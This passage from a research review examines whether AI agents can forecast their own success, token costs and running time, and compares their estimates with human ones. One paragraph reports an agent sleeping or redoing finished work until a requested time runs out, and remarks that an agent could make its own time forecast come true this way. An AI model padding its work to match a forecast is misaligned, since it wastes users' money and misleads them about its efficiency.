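*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from the same generation on office documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was very well calibrated on an easy chart-reading test, with 98% average confidence and 97% accuracy. It was overconfident on questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, where its confidence was still about 98% but its accuracy was about 82%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy, and close to calibrated on the documents when it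 received only the relevant ones.

Michael and colleagues also found that older models' confidence varies too little with difficulty. This helps explain the conclusion of the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) that small models are overconfident on nearly everything and large ones mainly on difficult tasks. If that is right, the engineer should expect fairly good estimates for jobs that are easy for her assistant and the most inflated estimates for jobs at the edge of its ability. She also most needs estimates for those harder jobs, and people give assistants harder work as they improve.

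Nothing suggests that greater ability alone will remove the bias. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) compared leading models and found that the more capable ones were still overconfident. It also studied on-policy distillation, in which a weaker model writes responses and learns from a stronger model's guidance on them. This method made models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, almost completely confident. A modified version, which matched the model's confidence to its measured success, let an 8-billion-parameter model reach calibration close to that of the leading models. Calibration therefore seems to depend at least as much on what developers train a model for as on its capability.

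## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own time, tokens and cost

An agent that misjudges whether it will succeed might still estimate its cost well, because the cost depends on how much it reads and writes, whether or not the result works. But it has to predict how many steps it will take, and an error in that prediction leads to a larger error in the total.

### How the bill grows with each call

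Every call sends the model the whole history of the job, so later calls cost more than early ones. Suppose an agent starts on the login bug with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 that the model writes and 1,500 that a tool returns. The first call then reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the twentieth 48,000. With a starting length $L$, growth $g$ per call and $K$ calls, the model reads

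$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(L + (k-1)g\bigr) = KL + g\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. For 20 calls that is 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 tokens. For 40 calls it is 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1.96 million. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the reading by 3.4.

The price rises less steeply, because providers discount text they have recently processed. Bai and colleagues give GPT-5's prices as $1.25 per million tokens for new input, $0.125 for re-read input and $10 for output. At those prices the two jobs cost:

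| | 20 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read for the first time | 48,000 ($0.06) | 88,000 ($0.11) |
| Tokens re-read | 532,000 ($0.07) | 1,872,000 ($0.23) |
| Tokens written | 10,000 ($0.10) | 20,000 ($0.20) |
| Total price | $0.23 | $0.54 |

The longer job costs 2.4 times as much. Re-reading is its largest expense, whereas writing is the largest in the short job, even though each re-read token costs an eightieth as much as a written one. The calculation assumes that the discount for re-reading always applies. Providers keep processed text only for a limited time, so an agent that waits too long for a slow test may be charged the full price again.

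A forecaster can easily predict far too few tokens. Expecting 20 calls when the job takes 40 leads to an underestimate by a factor of 3.4. Expecting all 40 calls but assuming each is as large as the first gives 400,000 tokens, a fifth of the real figure.

Costs are less regular in real jobs. When Bai and colleagues traced one repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 call by call, the cost of re-reading rose smoothly, but the total jumped whenever the agent opened a new file, ran tests or wrote a long script. Predicting the total cost therefore requires predicting what the agent will choose to do.

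### Agents' estimates of their own tokens

In April 2026, Bai and colleagues published the first large test of whether agents can predict their own token use. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Kimi K2, each attempted the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified four times. On average, a repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

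Token use varied widely between tasks and between runs of the same task. The most expensive task needed about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest. The 30-fold gaps between runs of one task were extreme cases. On a typical task, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the gap was widest on expensive tasks. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off as cost increased. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, which suggests that the agent was repeating work without making progress. That would be hard to predict from a bug description.

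Token use also varied by model. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on the same repairs. On the 100 tasks that every model failed, GPT-5 used under half a million more tokens than on those that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. An estimate based only on task difficulty would miss these differences. The experts' ratings of how long each repair would take a person also correlated only weakly with token use.

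The researchers gave each agent its usual tools and told it to predict how many tokens it would use to fix the problem, without fixing it. The agent could search the code and run existing tests, and then had to estimate the tokens for each stage, such as reading, debugging and checking, and add them up. The prompt included one worked example. Each model made three estimates per task.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of how many tokens it would write had the highest correlation with actual use, at 0.39. Kimi K2 reached 0.38 for the tokens it would read, but the other models predicted reading less well than writing, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the rest on both. All eight models underestimated their token use, especially for reading, where their estimates stayed low even when the actual counts ran into the millions.

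Chance limits how accurate any advance forecast can be, but it probably does not explain correlations this low. Bai and colleagues averaged their token figures over the four runs, which removes much of the random variation. Even if chance caused half the variance in single-run token counts, a perfect forecast would still have a correlation of about 0.89 with the four-run average.

Models tend to copy the numbers they see, so the worked example might have caused the low estimates. When the researchers removed it, most models stopped following the instructions, and only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave usable estimates. These two models' correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21 and they underestimated by more than before, so the example had been helping.

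### The price of asking

GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens to estimate a repair's token use as it used on the repair itself, while Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many. For most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested, the estimate cost less than half as much as the repair, and for Sonnet 4.5 it cost 32% as much. Using more tokens did not make the estimates more accurate, since Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated best with actual use among these four models.

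With Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4, the engineer would do better not to ask for an estimate. For the same money, the agent could attempt the repair twice, which would give her two actual costs and two chances of a working login service. When an estimate costs 32% as much as the job, it can pay for itself, but only if it leads her to cancel some jobs. To break even, she must cancel about one in three if the cancelled jobs cost the average amount, or one in six if they cost twice the average. With a correlation of 0.39, some of the jobs she cancels would have been cheap.

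GPT-5.2's low price makes its estimates more attractive, because even a rough estimate can be useful if it costs almost nothing. Bai and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a warning before very expensive jobs, but consider them too inaccurate for quoting a price.

### Ranges, and a forecaster built from past runs

In September 2026, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well agents can estimate a range for their token use. They recorded 11,712 runs of 240 tasks with six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks covered code repair, web-style search, exam questions and questions about long documents. The researchers asked the agents for low, middle and high estimates. The actual number of tokens was supposed to fall between the low and high estimates 90% of the time.

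They compared these answers with the forecasts of TokenCast, their statistical program fitted to past runs. TokenCast cuts a job into segments and describes each by its number of calls $n$, the growth in the history $g$, and a remainder $b$, which is the segment's cost minus $n$ times its starting length. When segment B follows segment A, the remainder for the two together is

$$b_{AB} = b_A + b_B + n_B\,g_A$$

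The last term is the number of tokens used in B to re-read what A added. In the 40-call job, each half has 20 calls, adds 40,000 tokens to the history and has a remainder of 380,000. The total is 40 × 10,000 + 380,000 + 380,000 + 20 × 40,000 = 1.96 million tokens, as before. Re-reading accounts for 800,000 of them, so a forecast that added separate estimates for the two halves and left out this term would miss 41% of the total.

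The researchers tested the ranges on 48 tasks that the agents ran many times.

| When the forecast was made | Forecaster | Ranges containing the actual figure | Average width (tokens) | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Agent | 52.7% | 354,300 | 3,334,600 |
| Before the work | TokenCast | 82.0% | 752,500 | 1,547,900 |
| After each call | Agent | 77.0% | 232,000 | 941,600 |
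| After each call | TokenCast | 91.2% | 379,100 | 574,300 |

The ranges agents gave before starting work contained the actual figure about half the time, so a customer who budgeted for the top of the range would often have run out. TokenCast's ranges were twice as wide and still contained the actual figure less than 90% of the time. The comparison favours TokenCast, because the researchers adjusted its ranges using a separate set of past runs but left the agents' ranges as stated. Anyone with records of past runs could widen an agent's ranges in the same way.

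When the outside forecaster predicted a single figure at the start of the work, its average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best rival method, and it did worse than that rival in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task type. Once the work was under way, its average error was 27.8% smaller than the best rival's. The next table gives the average error on the code repairs, in thousands of tokens. "Typical past run" means always predicting the median of the same model's earlier runs.

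| Model | Typical past run, before | Agent, before | TokenCast, before | Typical past run, under way | Agent, under way | TokenCast, under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 173 | 124 |

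The predictions these five agents made before starting beat the fixed prediction by 15% to 22%. The agents tested by Kaddour's group did worse, with success estimates less accurate than a fixed number. The five agents' errors were still large, since GPT-5.4's typical run used about 245,000 or 315,000 tokens, depending on the software that ran the agent.

Once work had begun, the agents' advantage over the fixed prediction shrank to between 3% and 13%, while TokenCast's was 33% to 54%. By then, TokenCast's most useful evidence was the length of the last request, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. The agents could see all of this in their history but made little use of it. TokenCast was also faster, taking about 33 milliseconds for all its forecasts in a run that typically lasted 129 seconds.

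The outside forecaster needs relevant records. When it forecast the rest of a job on a new kind of task, its errors were 47% larger than the agents' own. After the researchers gave it 20 tasks of that kind, its errors were 15% smaller than the agents'. An engineer with a new type of work would therefore do better to ask the agent at first and switch to forecasts based on her own records after a few dozen jobs. The agents might have done better at higher reasoning settings, because the researchers ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their lowest.

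### Estimates of running time

Time might be easier for models to predict than tokens because people often write about how long things take. Garikaparthi tested this with GPT-5, the older GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. The test used 68 short tasks in areas such as coding, summarizing and creative writing, each of which took between 1 and 90 seconds.

GPT-4o's typical estimate was 3.6 times too long, while GPT-5's was off by a factor of six. OLMo3-7B, like Qwen3-8B, tended to guess too low, and its estimates were not reliably related to the real times.

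A model that can't estimate its own speed might still predict which of two tasks will take it longer. On randomly chosen pairs the models were nearly always right, but those pairs often differed by a factor of two to four, and a rule such as "code takes longer than a summary" was enough. Garikaparthi therefore assembled 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. For example, coding a small memory cache took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled easier took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly on 2 of the 11. Random guessing would do that badly only about 3% of the time, so the model was probably judging by apparent difficulty. GPT-4o got six right and the small models five each, about what guessing would give.

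This test is harder than ordinary use because the pairs were chosen to defeat the obvious rule, and several differed by less than a second, which is too little to matter when planning a day's work. It shows how GPT-5 makes the judgment, but it is weak evidence of how often the judgment fails in practice.

The models' estimates were no more accurate after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In a smaller test with six multi-step jobs, GPT-5 finished each in about a minute, after predicting it would take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o spent about ten minutes on each of four jobs and afterwards estimated that each had taken 30 seconds or less.

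Newer agents do better, though they were tested on longer jobs. In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects, and timed them in separate runs with no limit.

| Agent's model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
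| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 |

All three models' forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the real times, so a user could remove part of the error by rescaling them. Sol's forecasts were about three times the real times on average, so dividing them by three would correct that bias. Fable's and Astra's forecasts were off by average factors of only 1.3 and 1.4, so most of their error was scatter, which rescaling can't remove. With a typical miss by a factor of 2.6, a task forecast to take 15 minutes could take as little as 6 minutes or as long as 39.

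Agents have improved most at recall because their logs now contain timestamps and the durations of commands, which they read. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a finished job had taken, Sol's typical answer was off by only 7%. When they removed the timestamps and other clues from the log, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from exam questions, which leave little trace apart from hidden reasoning.

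### Why estimates of time run high and estimates of tokens run low

These results are compatible because a job can use far more tokens and take far less time than a person would guess. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, a typical GPT-5.4 repair used at least a quarter of a million tokens but lasted about two minutes. About 99% of those tokens were input, most of which the model had read before, and a provider can process such text quickly by reusing its earlier computation.

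The usual explanation for why models overestimate their own time is that they quote human durations. Garikaparthi argues for this, and one of his tests gives it some support. GPT-5's typical estimate was 7.8 times too long at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest, probably because the model took longer at the higher setting and so came closer to human time. Newer models seem to make some allowance for their speed. In an early test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled person would need about four times as long as it would. The allowance may be too small, but that is a conjecture. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say they cannot tell from their experiments whether forecasts come from assumed writing speeds or from the timed tool calls in training data.

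Re-reading may partly explain why agents underestimate their token use. Text about programming rarely mentions that an agent's token count can include the same file 30 times, and a model that counted the file only once would predict far too few tokens, mostly on input. That matches the results of Bai and colleagues. Re-reading cannot be the only cause, because the token counts in the experiments by Lin and colleagues included only new text at each step, and the agents still underestimated their remaining use more often than they overestimated it. This was true of all 20 combinations of model and task type, including a warehouse simulation in which the budget was money, time and storage space. The agents probably also expect fewer steps than they need, as people do when they plan their own work.

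If so, an agent can overestimate time and underestimate tokens in the same forecast. Suppose the login repair takes 20 calls of six seconds each, or two minutes. An agent that expects ten calls of one minute each will predict ten minutes, five times too long, and will also predict far too few tokens. This explanation is untested. One test would be to ask the same agent separately for the number of calls, the tokens per call and the seconds per call.

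### Agents that track a budget as they work

Several groups have studied estimates that agents revise while they work. Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then replayed each run, stopping at every step to ask the same model what it still needed, or whether the task had become impossible.

On successful software repairs, the agents' predicted ranges contained the actual remaining cost least often for the open model Qwen3-235B (6.5% of the time) and most often for GPT-5.2 (44.3%). The agents also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth.

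The warnings still had some value. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model answered "impossible". This rule would have saved 28% of the tokens spent on failed runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and 64% with GPT-5.2, while lowering overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Large savings are possible even when a model's estimates are usually optimistic and it tends to recognize failure late, because a single early warning ends the run. The figures leave out the tokens needed to ask the model for an estimate at every step, which would reduce the savings.

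After researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, on examples, its accuracy in judging whether a puzzle was still solvable rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Even with further training, its predicted ranges for the remaining tokens still contained the true number only 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Models trained on one kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another.

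A program can also decide when to stop a run. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 repairs with a limit that changed with TokenCast's forecast. The runs used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than with a fixed limit, and the same share finished. The researchers did not check whether the repairs worked.

Other work tells the agent its budget instead of asking for a forecast. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) added a short note to each step with the number of tool calls the agent had used and had left. But this may not be enough for small models. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues gave versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters their total and remaining budget at every turn. Without further training, the models still struggled to succeed within it.

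Lamb and colleagues then trained the models with rewards that fell when they overspent. The trained models succeeded within budget much more often, spent more on harder tasks, and coped with budget sizes they had not met in training. A fixed penalty for any overspending was generally best at keeping the agents within budget, while a penalty that grew smoothly with the excess most often gave the highest rate of success within budget. The agents never had to state what a job would cost, but learning to fit their work to a budget may be more useful to an engineer with a spending limit.

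Agents' ability to forecast their running time also differs from their ability to control it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told their agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 only 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times, because Fable mostly stopped when it thought the job was finished. Astra's forecasts of its unrestricted running time were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but it missed a requested time by a factor of only 1.18.

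Astra did not always use the time well. It went back over earlier work near the end in 74 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, and slept until the time was up in 14. An agent could make its own time forecast come true by filling time like this. Longer limits seldom helped, and on nearly two thirds of tasks the score was the same at the longest request as at the shortest. But on one office task, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour, so a short limit that saves money on most jobs can greatly lower the score on a few.

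## AI estimates compared with human estimates, in speed and accuracy

An engineer who doesn't ask her coding assistant for an estimate has to make one herself or ask a colleague. How much the errors in AI estimates matter therefore depends on how good people's estimates are.

### How well people estimate their own work

People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. People can also underestimate how long a task will take someone else. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI on financial modelling, a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take a person 12.5 hours on average. The analysts who did them took more than 18 hours on average, with a range of 6.5 to 35. The estimate assumed a practised person using familiar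 methods, but the analysts had to follow an outside set of requirements and sometimes also prepare slides.

The clearest evidence about programmers comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real jobs, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. One developer had to fix a tool that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into several sentences. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, was assigned to work without it, and finished in 24 minutes.

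| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the work | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers could tell long jobs from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with actual times on jobs without AI and 0.64 on jobs with it. But they thought AI made them faster when it made them slower, and this belief hardly changed over months of work. One reason may be that they did each job only once. A developer who spends two hours on a repair with AI never learns how long it would have taken without it, and can go on believing it would have taken longer.

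The 19% slowdown was measured in early 2025, among developers who knew their code unusually well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers left some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR believes that AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, but can't tell from the trial by how much.

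People's own estimates are larger. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. Value is not the same as speed, so the survey doesn't directly contradict the trial. Still, the staff knew how wrong such impressions can be, and their lower figures are a reason to discount the others.

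### Developers and Claude on the same tickets

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) comes closest to directly comparing human and AI estimators. It used 1,000 tickets, short entries describing a bug or a wanted feature, from open-source software projects. Each ticket came with the developers' own estimate and the time they later tracked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how long the work would take people, rather than how long it would take the model itself. It saw only the title and description, and was prompted to reply with a number of hours and no explanation.

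| Estimator | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten finished tickets with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the actual times and ignores their size. Claude ordered the tickets nearly as well as the developers did. If the logarithms of the times and estimates roughly follow bell curves, an estimator with a rank correlation of 0.50 would pick the longer of two random tickets about 67% of the time, and one with 0.44 would do so about 65% of the time.

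The correlation of the logarithms also takes size into account, and it treats an estimate of two hours for a one-hour job the same as an estimate of 20 hours for a ten-hour job. Its square is the share of the variation in logarithmic working time that the estimates account for, about 45% for the developers and 21% for Claude. Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers', which is fair for ranking the tickets by working time but generous for predicting how long they take.

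Claude had much less information than the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took. The developers may also have had an advantage because someone who estimates four hours for a ticket may slow down or cut corners to finish in four hours. Claude's estimates could not influence the work this way.

Claude's estimates were also compressed, with short tickets getting estimates that were too long and long tickets getting estimates that were too short. Some of this is what a sensible forecaster with little information should do. Let $X$ be the logarithm of a ticket's actual time and $M$ the best estimate of $X$ that the ticket's text allows. What the text leaves out is unrelated to $M$, so, by the same reasoning that gave the ceiling on forecasts of token use,

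$$\frac{\text{spread of } M}{\text{spread of } X} = r$$

where $r$ is the correlation between them and spread means standard deviation. Suppose the tickets really run from 15 minutes to 16 hours. With an $r$ of 0.46, the best possible estimates would run only from about 45 minutes to about 5 hours. A 16-hour ticket gets too low an estimate because nothing in its description reveals the trouble ahead.

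Lack of information does not explain everything, because Claude's estimates also tended to be too high overall. The compression also appears in estimates unrelated to people's work. When Garikaparthi asked the small model OLMo3-7B to estimate its own running time, its estimates were 1.79 times the real figure on easy tasks and 0.39 times the real figure on very hard ones.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude gave the same answers when the wording changed, for example from "employee with appropriate skills" to "skilled professional". On 1,800 conversations, the logarithms of the estimates had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.93 between wordings. The correlation between Claude's estimates and tracked times was only 0.46, so Claude would probably repeat most of its error on the tickets if asked again.

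### Why a correlation of 0.83 is not better than 0.46

In 2026, METR reported a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithms of 34 AI time estimates and those of human estimates, which looks much better than Anthropic's figure. METR had collected 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in January. GPT-4o summarised each session and kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the result without AI.

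METR's 0.83 can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.46 because nobody tracked how long METR's tasks took without AI. Four staff members estimated that time for 26 of their own sessions, and a fifth estimated it for eight more from the finished code changes and task descriptions. The 0.83 therefore measures how well an AI's estimates agree with people's estimates. Both could be wrong in the same way, for example if both judged the work by the amount of code.

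Agreement with people puts only loose limits on accuracy. Write $J$ for the AI judge, $H$ for the human estimate and $T$ for the true time. If $r_{JH}$ and $r_{HT}$ are known, the third correlation must lie within

$$r_{JT} = r_{JH}\,r_{HT} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JH}^2)(1-r_{HT}^2)}$$

If METR's staff estimated as well as the developers in the ticket test, with a correlation of 0.67 to the true time, the judge's correlation with the true time could be anything from 0.14 to 0.97. That correlation would be 0.83 × 0.67, or 0.56, if the judge's estimates contained no information beyond what they shared with the human ones.

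The judge also had an easier job than Claude, because it saw the finished work, including the code, while Claude had to estimate from a description written beforehand. An engineer who wants to know what a login repair will cost also has only a description to work from.

METR reports that the judge's figures were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and that most were longer. It suggests several reasons, including that the judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left the session without complaining.

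### When a model estimates the savings from its own use

Anthropic ran the ticket test to support a larger claim. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and make two estimates for each, the hours a professional would have needed without AI and the minutes the user spent with it. The saving is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{with AI}}}{T_{\text{without AI}}}$$

Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI and that using Claude saved about 80% of the time. In the most extreme cases, people took 11 minutes to finish curriculum work that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours.

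Claude estimated both times in the fraction, the time with AI and the time without it. The ticket test checked only the estimates of unaided time, and only for software. The procedure also differed, since Claude gave only a number for each ticket but wrote a few sentences of reasoning for each conversation. Nobody checked the estimated times with AI against measured times. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't validated these estimates in the real world, and that Claude can't see what users do after the conversation ends, such as checking or correcting the result.

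The saving is sensitive to both problems. Take an invented job for which Claude estimates 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it.

| What really happened | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates were right | 90 | 18 | 80% |
| The unaided time was half the estimate | 45 | 18 | 60% |
| The user spent 30 more minutes checking and correcting | 90 | 48 | 47% |
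| Both errors occurred | 45 | 48 | none (7% longer) |

A twofold error in the unaided time is well within the range of error METR found for its judge. Anthropic lists several randomised trials alongside its own result. They found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss of time. Some of the trials used older models, so Claude's figure could still be more accurate for newer ones.

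Anthropic then extended the estimates to the whole economy and calculated that AI of that generation could add 1.8% a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years, if every business adopted it. The calculation also uses a third kind of estimate by Claude, the share of the working week that each occupation spends on each task. An error common to all three kinds of estimate would carry over into the final figure.

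Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells Claude and benefits if people believe that Claude saves a lot of time. That doesn't mean Claude's estimates are biased in its own favour. In METR's study, a rival company's model judged the work done with Claude and still usually gave longer estimates than people did of how long the work would take unaided, so models may generally overestimate human time. But such overestimates make Claude look more useful, and without tracked times a reader can't tell whether the error is honest.

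METR calculated the time people spent with Claude Code, instead of guessing it, by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed a message. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. One reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Of eight code changes that one member of staff reviewed, about half would not have happened without AI. Another reason is that the factor applies to only part of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

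### Whether models know what people find hard

To estimate how long a task would take a person, a model has to judge what people find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, on over 4,000 questions from US medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. Students had already answered the questions, so the difficulty of each question was known. The models saw each question with its correct answer and rated its difficulty.

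The models' ratings of question difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The average was 0.41 in mathematics and 0.13 in medicine. The stronger models mostly rated questions as easier than students found them, and the models agreed more with one another than with the students.

A likely cause is that the models know too much. Among the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Averaging a model's ratings over several such roles helped, probably because averaging cancels random errors. It raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47.

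The researchers also used the difficulty ratings to predict which questions each model would itself get wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing, and GPT-5's was 0.67. They conclude that models lack insight into their own limits. The test doesn't fully support this, because the researchers didn't ask the models to predict their own success. A model that judged difficulty for students perfectly would still score badly, because it would rate as hard many questions that it finds easy. The result does show that a model's rating of how hard a task is for people poorly predicts whether the model itself will succeed.

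The models' actual results can reveal more about human working time than their opinions do. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, collected the successes and failures of many models on many tasks and fitted

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a model's ability, $b$ is a task's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On 170 tasks with known human times, the difficulty $b$ rose in step with the logarithm of the human time and accounted for 81% of its variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human work.

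Liu and colleagues then used this relationship to predict human times on other tasks. On a set of computer security challenges, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the fastest human team's time. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times directly, giving them sample durations for guidance. Both models put the security challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On software repairs, their estimates spanned too narrow a range, as Claude's did on the tickets.

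The models' failures match human difficulty well here but matched it poorly on exams, and the range of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. The 170 tasks ran from single computer actions to long research projects, and almost any measure of difficulty would separate the easy ones from the hard ones. Exam questions are all short, and most models could answer most of the medical ones. The security test also left out challenges that no model could solve, so the method provides little information about jobs at the limit of AI's abilities.

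### Contests to predict the world

AI judgment looks very different in forecasting contests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest in which AI programs (bots) compete with a team of ten professional forecasters to predict future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots did against the professionals. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

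| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). This does not prove that the teams were equal, and the four best individual forecasters were all human. Other contests had similar results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems had probably caught up by July 2026 with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats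 some of the best human forecasters* reports.

These results come from the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals. The strongest entrants often combine models from several companies, look for data behind paywalls and have the models debate the answer. An agent estimating its chance of repairing a login service usually does none of this. AI forecasts of the world are therefore better than AI forecasts of their own performance partly because the former come from carefully built systems, while the latter come from asking a single question.

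### Why the world may be easier to predict than oneself

Feedback is probably the biggest difference between forecasting events and predicting one's own performance. A developer can give a bot only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, and compare it with what happened. The developer can then change the instructions and run the same questions again, which is impossible with a person, who remembers the outcome. Testing self-prediction this way would take thousands of attempts at real jobs, each costing money, and a new version of the model would make some of the results out of date.

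Evidence for forecasting public events is also easier to find. Elections, prices and company announcements leave a public record that a model can search. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that the main strength of AI forecasters is that they can use such evidence to base almost every part of a forecast on detailed historical frequencies, where people rely on judgment to save time. There is no comparable public record of how often a particular model has repaired a particular kind of login service.

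A question about whether an agent will succeed is also conditional, since it asks what will happen if the agent tries. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, around November 2025, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. The questions were about policies and elections, so this weakness might not extend to AI systems predicting their own success.

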